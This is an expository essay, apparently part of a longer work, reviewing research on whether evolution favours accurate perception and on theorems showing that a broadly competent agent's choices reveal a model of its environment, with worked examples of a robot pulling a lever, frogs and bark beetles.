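The theorem generalises this. With n possible perceptions, the probability that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction in a large population is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), taken over all possible payoff functions and priors. This lower bound is 50% for five perceptions, 80% for 11 and 98% for 101. The proof uses the fact that Fitness-only by definition picks the option with the highest expected payoff. Truth can therefore at best match it, which happens when both strategies favour the same option. Prakash and colleagues count the possible pairs of favoured options and put the chance of a match at 2/(n − 1).

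The mathematics of the example is right, but it doesn't show that an inaccurate model beats an accurate one. Fitness-only uses the true probability of every state of the world, as the third mouse used the true 10%. Truth starts with the same probabilities but keeps only its best guess. The example therefore shows that an agent shouldn't act on its best guess alone, which is uncontroversial. Prakash and colleagues reply in effect that they gave both strategies these probabilities only to compare them on equal terms, and that perception isn't really inference about an objective world. The published abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* accordingly presents the result as following from the assumption that perception is such inference. But then the theorem shows nothing about organisms that don't know the probabilities.

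The result also depends heavily on the phrase "over all possible payoff functions", since Prakash and colleagues let payoffs be almost arbitrary, with sudden jumps between neighbouring states. If payoffs instead never differ by more than some small amount ε between states that produce the same perception, an agent using the Truth strategy misjudges each option by at most ε, so it loses at most 2ε by choosing wrongly. As perceptions become finer, this loss approaches zero, even while the theorem's probability of extinction approaches 100%.

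In a companion paper, *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues argue that payoff functions generally don't preserve the structure of the world, such as the order of quantities. A simple count makes this plausible. If 11 levels of a resource all have different payoffs, there are 11!, or about 40 million, ways to rank them by payoff, and in only two does the payoff steadily rise or fall as the amount increases. But the count gives payoffs that jump up and down at every step the same weight as payoffs that rise to a peak and then fall, even though similar amounts of a real resource like water or salt usually have similar effects.

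### One set of senses, many goals

Hoffman's argument is still good when payoffs are smooth, if there is only one task. Imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If it sees moderately salty pools as green and all other pools as red, it can choose well, though it can't tell fresh water from very salty water. Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, rebuilt Hoffman's model for a case like this. An agent observes a quantity between 0 and 1, assigns it one of four signals and picks the option with the highest-ranked signal. When the payoff peaks in the middle, the best strategy that keeps the signals in the order of the quantity earns 0.48 on average, and the best one that ignores the order earns 0.67.

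Martínez then gave the agent a second source of information, modelled on bark beetles, which judge a tree by its smell and the colour of its bark. In the model, a weak smell (0.2) is best if the bark is dark and a strong one (0.8) if it is light. The best strategy that builds both payoffs into the smell signals scores 0.44. A truthful strategy, whose signals rank smells by strength, scores 0.66 because the beetle can pick the weakest smell on dark bark and the strongest on light bark. Part of this gain comes from letting the choice depend on the bark, which the losing strategies don't do. But the beetle can use the bark this way only because its smell signals still tell it how strong the smell is, rather than how good the tree is. The truthful strategy wins once the two best smell strengths are more than about 0.15 apart.

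Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, simulated evolution to test how having many goals affects perception. Each agent saw each of 11 levels of a resource as either red or green. The researchers called an agent's perception *veridical* (truthful) if all the levels of one colour lay below all those of the other. About 99% of the random starting population failed this test. In each generation, 1,000 agents made 100 choices each. An agent knew the payoffs for its current task and picked the colour with the higher expected payoff, but it couldn't change which levels looked red. Agents that earned more had more offspring, and each of an offspring's 11 colours had a 0.1% chance of switching. The researchers left out payoffs that only rise or only fall as the resource increases, since these trivially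 favour truthful perception.

For each number of tasks, they ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations. With one task, truthful perception became the most common type in 8% of simulations, mostly because the best levels happened to lie near one end. The figure was 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

An animal can benefit from truthful perception without having hundreds of goals. The researchers drew these tasks at random, and many were alike. In further simulations with only two tasks, truthful perception won about 10% of the time when the payoffs were nearly identical, 91% when they overlapped by half and 100% when they overlapped by a tenth. As with the animal and its rustle, a second decision favors accuracy only if it calls for something different from the first. For example, if the frog also eats larvae that live in fresh water, its red pools include both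 the best and the worst places to feed.

In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about changing environments. In their model, picking up information that has no apparent use raises an organism's fitness, up to a point.

Both sides accept that selection acts only on fitness. They disagree about whether an organism can fit its perceptions to one payoff at a time. Prakash and colleagues say their theorem covers changing payoffs, because at each moment both strategies face the same ones. This is true if Fitness-only can recalculate its expected payoffs. Suppose food A spoils and its payoff drops from 20 to 2. The expected payoffs become about 3.6 for signal 1 and 3.0 for signal 2, so signal 1 is now better. An organism that still has the probabilities of the three foods can work this out, but one whose senses deliver only the old expected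 payoffs, 5 and 6.6, will keep choosing signal 2.

Hoffman could avoid this problem if perception changed with the goal, so that a pool looked different to a hungry frog than to one about to lay eggs. Berke and colleagues doubt that human perception works this way. People who know that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equally long still see one as longer. Some studies found that wearing a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper, but the effect vanished when experimenters gave participants another reason for wearing it. Whether goals change perception remains controversial, and Berke and colleagues present their argument as conditional on perception not changing with the goal. They also expect the argument to fail for an organism with more dimensions of perception than tasks, because it could devote a separate dimension to each task. They suggest that Hoffman may be right about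 animals with very few goals, such as dung beetles.

What counts as truthful perception in these simulations is also very limited. With 2,000 tasks, 82% of the agents ended up seeing the lowest five or six salt levels as one colour and the rest as the other. Such a frog can tell a fairly fresh pool from a fairly salty one without needing to represent anything about what salt is.

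## Proofs that broad competence reveals a model of the environment

The more varied an agent's tasks are, the fewer false beliefs work for all of them. Simulations of evolving perception show this only as a tendency, but Richens and colleagues prove an exact version. If an agent does well enough at every goal up to a certain complexity, anyone who knows what it would choose can work out the transition probabilities of its world to within a known error.

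In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a similar-sounding result, the "good regulator theorem", which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it. Richens and colleagues think it proves only that, under several strong assumptions, the best controller has a fixed response to each state. That response could be the same in every state, so a robot that always pulled a lever, whatever it saw, could count as having a model.

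### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to worlds with finitely many states, where the agent has at least two actions and always sees the current state. The transition probabilities must stay the same over time, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The robot's corridor meets these conditions if the robot can push the door shut after it opens.

In the theorem, an agent is a policy that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and the theorem concerns all goals up to some depth n.

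The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds).

Suppose the robot has one attempt to get through, and chooses a side passage that is clear 60% of the time over a lever that works 70% of the time. Its chance of success is 6/7 of the best possible, so its failure rate for that goal is about 0.14. An agent that makes the best choice has a failure rate of zero, even if bad luck stops it from reaching the goal. The theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random, but nothing else about how it works inside or how it was trained.

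### Reading the lever's odds from the robot's choices

Planning produces a policy from a model and a goal, and Richens and colleagues reverse this by deriving the model from the policy and the goals.

To find out how often the lever works, they would give the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. The first is to press a blue button, then pull the lever ten times, each time with the door shut, and have the door open at most k times. The second is to press a red button, then make ten pulls in the same way and have the door open more than k times. (Any two different actions can replace the buttons.) The robot can't press both buttons first, so its first action commits it to one of the two ways.

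After each pull, the robot has to get back to the lever with the door shut. It can take as long as it likes, so a competent robot always manages this. Its only influence on whether it succeeds is therefore its first choice, and the best chance of success with the blue button is

P(at most k) = Σ C(10, r) × 0.7^r × 0.3^(10 − r), summed from r = 0 to k,

where C(10, r) is the number of ways to choose which r of the ten pulls succeed.

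| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than k |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than k |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most k |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most k |

An optimal robot picks "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" from k = 7. The midpoint of the switch is 6.5 successes in ten pulls, a rate of 0.65. The algorithm of Richens and colleagues gives this estimate, as does a more general formula in Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026).

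The true rate is 0.7, but ten pulls can't give a more precise estimate, because an optimal robot would switch at the same point for any rate between about 0.645 and 0.741. With 100 pulls, it would switch at k = 70, giving an estimate of 0.695.

The estimate uses only the robot's choice of first action for each k, so nobody has to watch the door and count how often the lever works. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

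A robot with a failure rate below 0.38 switches exactly where the optimal one does, so it gives the same answer. The mistake with the lowest failure rate in this test is picking "more than 7", which has a 38% chance of success instead of 62%, a failure rate of 0.38. If we allow a failure rate of 0.5, the robot might switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

### How accurate the recovered model is

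For an agent with failure rate δ on goals up to depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the lever, P = 0.7, so 2P(1 − P) = 0.42. If the robot is optimal, the bound is 0.1 at depth 43 and 0.01 at depth 4,201. A test with m pulls has depth 2m + 1, because each pull, each result and the button press count as separate sub-goals. These depths therefore correspond to 21 and 2,100 pulls. Guaranteeing one more decimal place requires goals about a hundred times as deep.

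The actual error is often smaller than the guarantee allows. At depth 21 the guarantee allows an error of about 0.14, whereas the ten-pull test was off by 0.05. Richens and colleagues show that for a nearly perfect agent, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n.

More surprisingly, the bound holds for any failure rate below 1. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 needs to achieve only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, yet at depth 421 the bound for the lever is again 0.1. This is possible because the chance of winning a bad bet approaches zero as the number of pulls grows. The chance that at most 60% of pulls succeed is 35% with ten pulls but only about 2% with 100, so an agent that bet on it with 100 pulls would fall short of even that tenth.

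The error bound can be too loose to show that an agent's model includes rare events. If an action has some effect 1% of the time, the bound at depth 43 is about 0.02, twice the effect's probability, so an agent could treat the effect as impossible and still do well on all goals of that depth.

### Agents that are good at some goals and hopeless at others

A realistic agent may do very well on most goals and fail completely at a few. Its worst failure rate is then 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested experimentally whether their method would still work in this case.

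The researchers generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. Their agents first took random actions in this world for between 500 and 10,000 steps, learned a model from the results, and then used the model to plan. The researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience. The algorithm had access only to the agents' choices, not their models.

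Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth, but the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities fairly well. With 500 steps of experience and goals of up to depth 10, the average error was 0.171. With 10,000 steps, it was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.031 at both depth 200 and depth 600.

Deeper goals probably stopped helping because the remaining error was in the agents' own models. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so an agent that wandered for 10,000 steps tried each about 100 times on average. If an outcome has a 20% chance, an estimate from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03. The algorithm seems to have recovered the agents' models almost perfectly, including their mistakes. But these agents already had explicit models, so the experiment doesn't show whether model-free agents would acquire them.

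Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that uneven ability is unavoidable for any less-than-optimal agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. For any failure rate below 1, such an agent does worse on some goal, though that goal may be very deep. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a fixed depth. But it means we can't expect to learn an imperfect agent's world as accurately as we like just by testing the agent on ever deeper goals.

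Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, asking the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. For ten pulls of the lever, seven successes (27%) are more likely than six (20%) or eight (23%), and their formula gives an estimate of 7.5/11, or 0.68. In one example at a depth of 100, their bound on the error is about 0.007, compared with 0.053 for the 2025 bound. But to certify that the agent is right about a transition, the tester needs to know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. The method is therefore better suited to auditing an agent in a known environment than to learning about an unknown one.

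They used it to predict where an agent would be reliable in a maze with 625 cells. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

### Average performance and random choices

Nayebi replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over the test goals, and also lets the agent choose at random. Suppose the better of two bets has a chance u of winning, the other has a chance 1 − u, and the agent picks the worse bet with probability w. Its failure rate is then

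δ = w × (2u − 1)/u.

At k = 6, the better bet on the lever has a 65% chance of winning, so an agent that picks the worse bet a tenth of the time has a failure rate of about 0.046. Mistakes on nearly even bets barely raise the failure rate, but an agent with a low average failure rate can't often be wrong about lopsided bets.

Nayebi gets an estimate from such an agent by adding up its probabilities of choosing "more than k" for every k from 0 to the number of pulls, m, then subtracting one half and dividing by m. For a robot that makes the better choice 90% of the time for every k, the sum is 7 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 6.7, so the estimate is (6.7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.62. Nayebi proves that the average error of such estimates is at most a term that shrinks like 1/√m plus a term proportional to the average failure rate.

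This is a more realistic assumption, and it explains why agents that fail completely at some goals can still reveal a good model. But the conclusion is also only about averages, which makes it quite weak in a large world. In a world with 1,000 states, the probabilities of the possible next states after any action add up to one, so their average is 0.001. An agent that always bet on "at most k" would look as if it thought every transition impossible, and the average error of that model would be only 0.001, even though the agent knew nothing about what any action does. A low average error means little unless the tests include enough transitions that are likely to happen. Nayebi imposes a condition of this kind on some of the paper's other results, to exclude agents that always give the same answer.

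Nayebi also shows that a perfect transition function leaves some questions about cause and effect open. The function gives the probability that the door will open if the robot pulls the lever. But suppose the robot can also kick the door open, again with a 70% chance, and a pull has just failed. A kick at that moment would have failed too if pulls and kicks fail because of the same stuck latch, but it probably would have worked if they fail for unrelated reasons. The transition function is the same in both cases, so we can't learn which is true even from an optimal agent's choices.

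In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proves a recovery theorem for agents that choose at random, which requires a failure rate below one half. This limit cannot be raised. An agent that picks the blue or red button by tossing a coin has a 50% chance of success on each of these tests. The best possible agent succeeds at most 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate is never above 0.5, even though it knows nothing about the lever.

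### Recovering the model with simpler goals

The goals in the original proof are long. "At most seven of ten pulls succeed" covers 968 sequences of successes and failures, and "more than seven" covers the other 56. With 100 pulls, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences. If the proof required simpler goals, it would be easier to believe that real agents are competent at them.

Cifuentes needs only two sequences per goal. The robot chooses between r successes in a row and s failures in a row, which have probabilities P^r and (1 − P)^s. Ten successes in a row with the lever have a probability of 2.8%. Two failures in a row have a probability of 9% and three have 2.7%, so an optimal robot chooses two failures over ten successes, but ten successes over three failures. These two choices put P between about 0.698 and 0.755. Richens and colleagues used similar goals in their experiment but gave weaker guarantees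 for them.

Cifuentes proves that for agents that don't choose at random and have a failure rate below one half, the error with these goals shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 0.0009 at n = 10,000, compared with 0.01 for 1/√n. Competence at far fewer goals now reveals more about the environment.

### When the conditions change

In all these results, only the goals vary. *Robust agents learn causal world models* instead fixes the goal and varies the world. The agent makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, based on what it observes, and someone then changes how one or more variables in its environment behave. The agent knows what changed but can't practise under the new conditions. Its *regret* is how much worse it does on average than the best possible policy.

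The paper's example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has already had some treatment. To put numbers on this, suppose 80% of patients had a disease before treatment, the treatment cured a randomly chosen fraction q of them, and the doctor should label patients high-risk if they are more likely than not to still be ill. The chance that a patient is still ill is 0.8 × (1 − q), which falls below one half when q passes 37.5%. If we ask the doctor about many values of q and see the decision change at 37.5%, we can calculate that the original rate was 0.5/(1 − 0.375), or 80%.

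Changes of this kind can also reveal what causes what. Suppose patients with the disease tend to have a fever, and another treatment suppresses only the fever. That treatment will reduce the number of patients with the disease if the fever causes the disease, but not if the disease causes the fever. A doctor who makes good decisions on both kinds of ward must act in line with whichever is true, though records from an ordinary ward might not show which it is.

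Richens and Everitt generalise this procedure. They show that one can use an optimal agent's decisions under all mixtures of such changes to recover the graph of which variables cause which, and the probabilities, for every variable that affects how well the agent's decision turns out. If the agent has a small regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities are proportional to it, and the graph may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret under such changes.

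This theorem comes closer to showing accuracy about hidden causes than any result about goals, because its variables can include ones that the agent never observes. But the agent has to do well under changes to those variables. For example, a robot might bet on whether pulling a lever will open a door. To apply the theorem to the latch, we would have to tell the robot things like "someone has oiled the latch" and find that it adjusted its bets correctly. A robot whose model contains an attendant instead of a latch would not know how to use this information, but an agent can be very successful without ever facing such a test.

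The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, so it doesn't apply to a robot that pulls the lever itself. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proof to such cases. The theorem holds only for "almost all" environments, and the exceptions are finely balanced cases. For example, a variable might change how widely results vary but not how good they are on average, so the best decision never depends on it.

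### Do the tests already ask for the answer?

A sceptic could say that the 2025 theorem's conclusion follows too easily from its assumptions. An agent that chooses between "at most seven of ten" and "more than seven of ten" is just answering a question about how often the lever works. If it answers many such questions correctly, it is unsurprising that we can work out the rate from its answers.

The later papers give the objection a good deal of support. Cifuentes notes that the test goals depend on the world only through the one probability they measure. After its first action, an agent can move at random until it returns to the lever, so it doesn't need to know its way around and only has to get the arithmetic right. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish things its goals never test.

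However, more ordinary goals can test the same knowledge. Richens and colleagues suggest that many other sets of tasks would probably work too. Suppose a robot believes that every chance of success is the square of its true value, so it gives the lever a 49% chance instead of 70%, and a passage that is clear 60% of the time a 36% chance. If it has to choose between two plans in which every step must succeed the first time, it always chooses correctly, because squaring doesn't change which of two probabilities is larger. But suppose it has to choose between two pulls of the lever, either of which may open the door, and one try at a passage that is clear 90% of the time. The two pulls have a 91% chance of success, but the robot estimates 74% for them and 81% for the passage, so it chooses the passage.

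An errand with a second chance exposed this robot's mistake about frequencies, though nobody had asked it about them. Tasks can expose such a mistake when they call for different actions at different probabilities, as with the animal that hears a rustle in three different places. So the theorem is informative, but its significance depends almost entirely on its premise. If an agent is good at all goals up to depth 43, it must have the lever's rate roughly right. But an agent called "general" because it runs many kinds of errands may never have faced a choice that depended on the exact rate, and the theorem gives no reason to think that it would choose well if it did.

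### A model in the policy, whether or not the agent uses it

The conference version of *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) says that a sufficiently general agent "must have learned a predictive model of its environment". The longer version says more carefully that the theorem proves the existence of a model "encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use", whereas the conference wording sounds like a claim about what goes on inside the agent.

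Richens and colleagues also treat recovering an agent's model as separate from showing that the model is accurate. Suppose a robot plans well but wrongly believes that the lever works 90% of the time. In the ten-pull test it will switch at k = 9, and the algorithm will return 0.85, a fair estimate of the robot's belief but a poor estimate of how often the lever works. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the algorithm recovers that model with the same error bound. To conclude that the model is also true of the world, we need the robot's actual success. This robot's failure rate would reveal its false belief, because it would bet on more than eight successes in ten, which has a 15% chance, when the alternative has an 85% chance.

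Even if the model is accurate in this sense, the agent may never consult it. Suppose an engineer calculates and lists the best first action for every ten-pull test in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. The list has 22,000 entries, because there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and 11 values of k for each. A robot that looks up its first action in this list, and then wanders until it has made its ten attempts, is optimal on all these tests. The algorithm will extract the transition function from this robot just as well as from one that plans.

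The two robots differ in the same way as Ophelia and the traveller who had learned each trip separately. Both policies encode the lever's success rate of 0.7, but only the planner uses it. If a technician oils the latch so that the lever works 90% of the time, the planner needs to change only that number, but the other robot's list needs separate corrections to the entries for k = 7 and k = 8.

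## What narrow competence and hidden states leave undetermined

Richens and colleagues can infer the lever's success rate from a robot's choices only because the robot does well at many long goals and always sees which state it is in. Most successful agents don't meet these conditions. Many do a single job, look only one step ahead, or depend on things they can't see. Several results show exactly how much we can learn from such agents' success, and it is often very little.

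### What the good regulator theorem proves

A *regulator* keeps a system steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Engineers used to see modelling the system as only one way to design a regulator. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that a model is necessary. They concluded that a brain, so far as it succeeds in keeping its owner alive, must form a model of its environment. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* counts over 1,700 citations of the paper, but notes that people still dispute whether the paper proves the claim in its title.

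The proof is about how predictable a regulator makes the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it gives the outcome the lowest possible entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. Suppose the weather is mild half the time and cold half the time. In mild weather the heater stays off and the room is at 20°C. In cold weather the heater picks at random between a medium setting, which gives 20°C, and a high one, which gives 22°C. The room is then at 20°C three quarters of the time, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If the heater always picked the medium setting, the entropy would be zero. So an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same conditions. It might still mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby call such regulators "unnecessarily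 complex". The simplest optimal regulators have one fixed action for each state of the system, and for Conant and Ashby this makes them models of the system.

But suppose a room is so well insulated that it stays at 20°C in any weather as long as the window is shut. A device that always keeps the window shut is an optimal regulator with a fixed action for every kind of weather, so it counts as a model of the weather, though nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. A heater that held a room at a steady 45°C would be optimal too. Conant and Ashby saw part of this problem, and remark that "model" has so many definitions that one could make almost any claim true by adjusting them, including the one in their title. They thought their own definition was natural enough to avoid this.

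Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggests that the title and summary of the original Good Regulator paper may be the most misleading ever put on a mathematics paper. Wentworth adds that the proof assumes the regulator already sees the system's state perfectly, so it doesn't have to infer it. A device that merely copied the state to its output could count as a model.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, keep the slogan true by changing what "model" means. An observer first decides which conditions count as good. If the agent is a good regulator, there is a set of paired agent and environment states in which every pair is good, and the system never leaves that set once inside it. The observer can then treat each agent state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it. These beliefs are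 never false while the system stays in the set, but they may be trivial. The device that keeps the window shut has only one internal state, which amounts to the belief that the weather could be anything. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer imposes the model, and that another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same system. Every good regulator has an accurate model on this definition, so learning that an agent has one is no reason to expect it to be right in any of the three senses.

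### A regulator that has to remember

Wentworth repairs the theorem by splitting the regulator's information into two rounds. The regulator first receives evidence about the system and has to store something from it. It learns only later which "game" it is playing, meaning which decision it has to make and what is at stake.

The animal that hears a rustle could be in this position. Suppose it learns only after the rustle which of three decisions it faces: whether to run for cover, leave its feeding patch or move its young. Running is worthwhile if the chance of a predator is above 5%, leaving the patch if it is above 12%, and moving the young if it is above 30%. If a soft rustle means a 10% chance and a loud one a 20% chance, the animal has to remember which it heard, because it should stay at the patch after a soft rustle and leave after a loud one. If a loud rustle meant only an 11% chance,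 the animal could forget which it heard, because the difference would not change any of the three decisions.

Wentworth assumes that the games are varied enough for any two different sets of probabilities to require different choices in at least one game. He also assumes that storing information uses resources, so an optimal regulator stores as little as it can. He proves that its memory is then equivalent to the correct probabilities of the system's states, given the evidence. The animal would remember two rustles differently if they implied different dangers, and identically if the only difference was whether they came from the left or the right. If storage used no resources, the animal could do just as well by storing the raw sound and working out the danger later.

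This is a much better result because it covers what the agent stores internally, not just its policy. It establishes a kind of accuracy under change, since the agent is ready for a game it hasn't yet seen. But how much accuracy it establishes depends mostly on how varied the games are. If every game depends only on whether the door will open, the robot can play perfectly by remembering the chance that it will, and its memory need not distinguish a latch from an attendant.

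### Agents that look one step ahead

At the other extreme is an agent that is perfect at every goal it has to achieve with its very next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy sets no limits on any transition probability. They consider an environment in which every action has the same chances of leading to each next state. Every policy is optimal there, because the choice of action makes no difference. So whatever the agent does, its behaviour is compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for the probability we want to know.

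Suppose the robot has to get the door open at the next step and can either pull the lever or kick the door. If it is optimal and pulls the lever, the lever must be at least as likely to work as a kick, but the chances of success could be 70% and 60%, or 2% and 1%. The test with ten pulls was more informative because the number of successes in ten pulls depends on the success rate itself.

The theorem is about an observer who knows nothing about the environment except what the agent's choices reveal. If the observer knows the odds of even one alternative, and can vary them, the agent's immediate choices become informative again. When the robot had one attempt to get through and chose between the lever and a side passage, we could place the lever's rate between 60% and 80% from its choices because we knew how often the passage was clear.

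An agent can therefore succeed as often as possible at everything it attempts by knowing which available action is best, even if it has no idea how good that action is.

### What one goal reveals

In machine learning, an agent usually tries to maximise its total *reward*, a number it receives at each step. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask how much we learn about an unknown environment by finding out which policy earns the most reward in it. For an environment with n states and m actions, where the reward depends only on the state, their answer is exactly n log₂ m bits. One bit is the information we get from the result of a fair coin toss.

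Imagine a corridor with two states, door shut and door open, and two actions, pulling the lever and waiting. The robot gets a reward whenever the door is open, so its best policy in each state is to take the action more likely to leave the door open at the next step. Before we know the policy, every success rate for the lever from 0% to 100% seems equally likely, so our best estimate is 50%. If we learn that the best policy pulls the lever when the door is shut, we know that pulling opens the door more often than waiting does. Our best estimate for the lever rises to 67%, but no rate above zero is ruled out. This comparison gives us one bit of information, and the comparison for the open door gives us a second.

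For any two policies A and B, the general proof pairs each environment where A is best with one where B is best. It does this by swapping the effects of their two actions in every state where they choose differently. B then gets exactly the results that A got before, so B is best in the new environment. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments. There are mⁿ policies, so learning which one is best leaves only one part in mⁿ of those environments, which amounts to log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits of information.

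Richens and colleagues tested their agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. In a world of that size, the best policy provides about 46 bits of information. A full description of the world needs a probability for each of 20 next states, for every one of the 100 combinations of state and action. Each set of 20 probabilities adds up to one, so only 19 of them are free, which makes 1,900 free probabilities in total. The best policy provides about a fortieth of a bit for each.

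The choice of reward doesn't affect how much the policy reveals, as long as the reward isn't the same in every state. An elaborate reward reveals no more than a reward for reaching one particular state, because either way the policy is a list of n choices among m actions. Adding a second reward doesn't always reveal more. If we instead reward the robot in the two-state corridor for a shut door, its best policy is to make the opposite choice in each state, which we could have predicted. In larger environments, new rewards can require new comparisons and so reveal more.

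The figure depends on what we believed beforehand. Harwood and colleagues start from a uniform prior, which makes all possible environments equally likely, though any prior that treats the actions alike gives the same answer. Someone already 90% sure that pulling beats waiting would learn only about 0.47 bits, on average, from finding out which is better. A robot that looked up its action in a 20-entry list would carry all 46 bits, and its success would show that it was accurate about outcomes only in having the right entry for each state.

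### When the agent can't see the state

An agent often receives only *observations*, which don't tell it exactly what state the world is in. Nayebi explains that this undermines the recovery of a model because several hidden states can fit the same observation. The agent's chance of achieving a goal is then an average over those states, and different hidden processes can produce the same average.

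Sometimes a longer test would reveal the difference. If a hidden part in the lever breaks at the 1,001st pull, no goal involving 1,000 pulls or fewer can distinguish this lever from one that lasts forever. In other cases, such as the latch and the attendant, no test of any length will reveal the difference.

Even an optimal agent's predictions about what it will observe may not show in its choices. Nayebi proves this with an example that we can adapt to the corridor. Suppose the door is permanently locked or unlocked, and the robot can't tell which until it tries. The chance that it is unlocked is 60% in one world and 90% in another. If the robot pulls ten times, the door opens either every time or never. So for every k from 0 to 9, a bet on "more than k" successes has a 60% chance of winning in one world and a 90% chance in the other. The optimal robot makes this bet for every one of these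 k in both worlds, so there is no switching point from which to infer the chance. Repeated pulls revealed the rate in the earlier case because each was independent, but here the later pulls only repeat the result of the first.

Nayebi solves this by offering the robot lotteries with known odds. The robot chooses between betting that the door will open and taking a lottery ticket that wins 5% of the time, then 15%, and so on up to 95%. If the door has a 60% chance of being unlocked, an optimal robot prefers the door to six of the ten lotteries, and if it has a 90% chance, to nine of them. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average failure rate of δ, estimates based on these choices have an average squared error of at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, this means a typical error of no more than 0.05. With a failure rate of 1%, the limit rises to 0.15.

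Another solution is to let the robot start again. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* proves that if resets allow the same situation to recur, an agent that is optimal at a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. Suppose each reset determines anew whether the door is locked. The robot can then bet that the door will open on at most k of ten mornings, or on more than k. As k increases, it will switch to "at most k" at k = 6 if the chance of the door opening is 60%, but at k = 9 if the chance is 90%. If a reset returns the agent to only roughly the same state of knowledge, the method has a small additional error but needs far fewer attempts.

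Both methods reveal what the agent expects to observe, which is accuracy about outcomes. Neither reveals what it takes to be behind the observations.

Cifuentes seems to prove the much stronger result that the original kind of recovery works even if the agent observes nothing useful. For example, suppose a robot with no sensors has to bet on whether the latch will stick at most three times in ten pulls. After placing its bet, it can move about at random until it has pulled the lever ten times. It may win without finding out, but to choose the right bet, it has to know roughly how often the latch sticks.

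The explanation is that these goals refer to the hidden states themselves. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent might not need to know anything about the underlying world. He also notes that the result might fail if the agent had to hurry, since moving at random would no longer be optimal. (The theorem doesn't cover the door that is locked for good, because it requires that the agent can get from any state to any other.)

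This is one of the few results that establish accuracy about hidden causes, and it does so by testing the agent on those causes. Someone has to open the wall and count how often the latch sticks before anyone can know whether the robot won its bet. The method can therefore work for causes hidden only from the agent, but nobody could score a bet about something unobservable in van Fraassen's sense.

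### What an agent has to remember

An agent can often use memory to make up for what it can't see. Suppose the robot tries the door in the morning and then drives to the far end of the corridor, where it sees the same blank wall whether or not the door opened. It has to bet on whether the door will open in the afternoon. If the chance of that is 80% after a success and 20% after a failure, the robot should bet differently in the two cases, even though it sees the same wall.

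Nayebi proves that an agent that doesn't keep such cases apart can't do as well on these bets as one that does. If the robot's memory is the same after a success as after a failure, the robot has to bet on the door with the same probability q in both cases. Its failure rate is then 0.75 × (1 − q) after a success and 0.75 × q after a failure, so the average is 0.375 whatever q is. A robot with a lower average failure rate must remember something about the morning. Nayebi also shows that if two successful agents both keep only the distinctions that matter for the same set of confident bets, their memories are equivalent apart from labelling. This result doesn't cover distinctions that never change which bet is best.

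*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to work out which of several environments they are in. Suppose two environments look the same at some point that every good policy passes through, but require different actions there. Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent is close enough to optimal in both, its memory at that point must tend to differ between them. If one action is good enough in both, the agent doesn't need to tell them apart.

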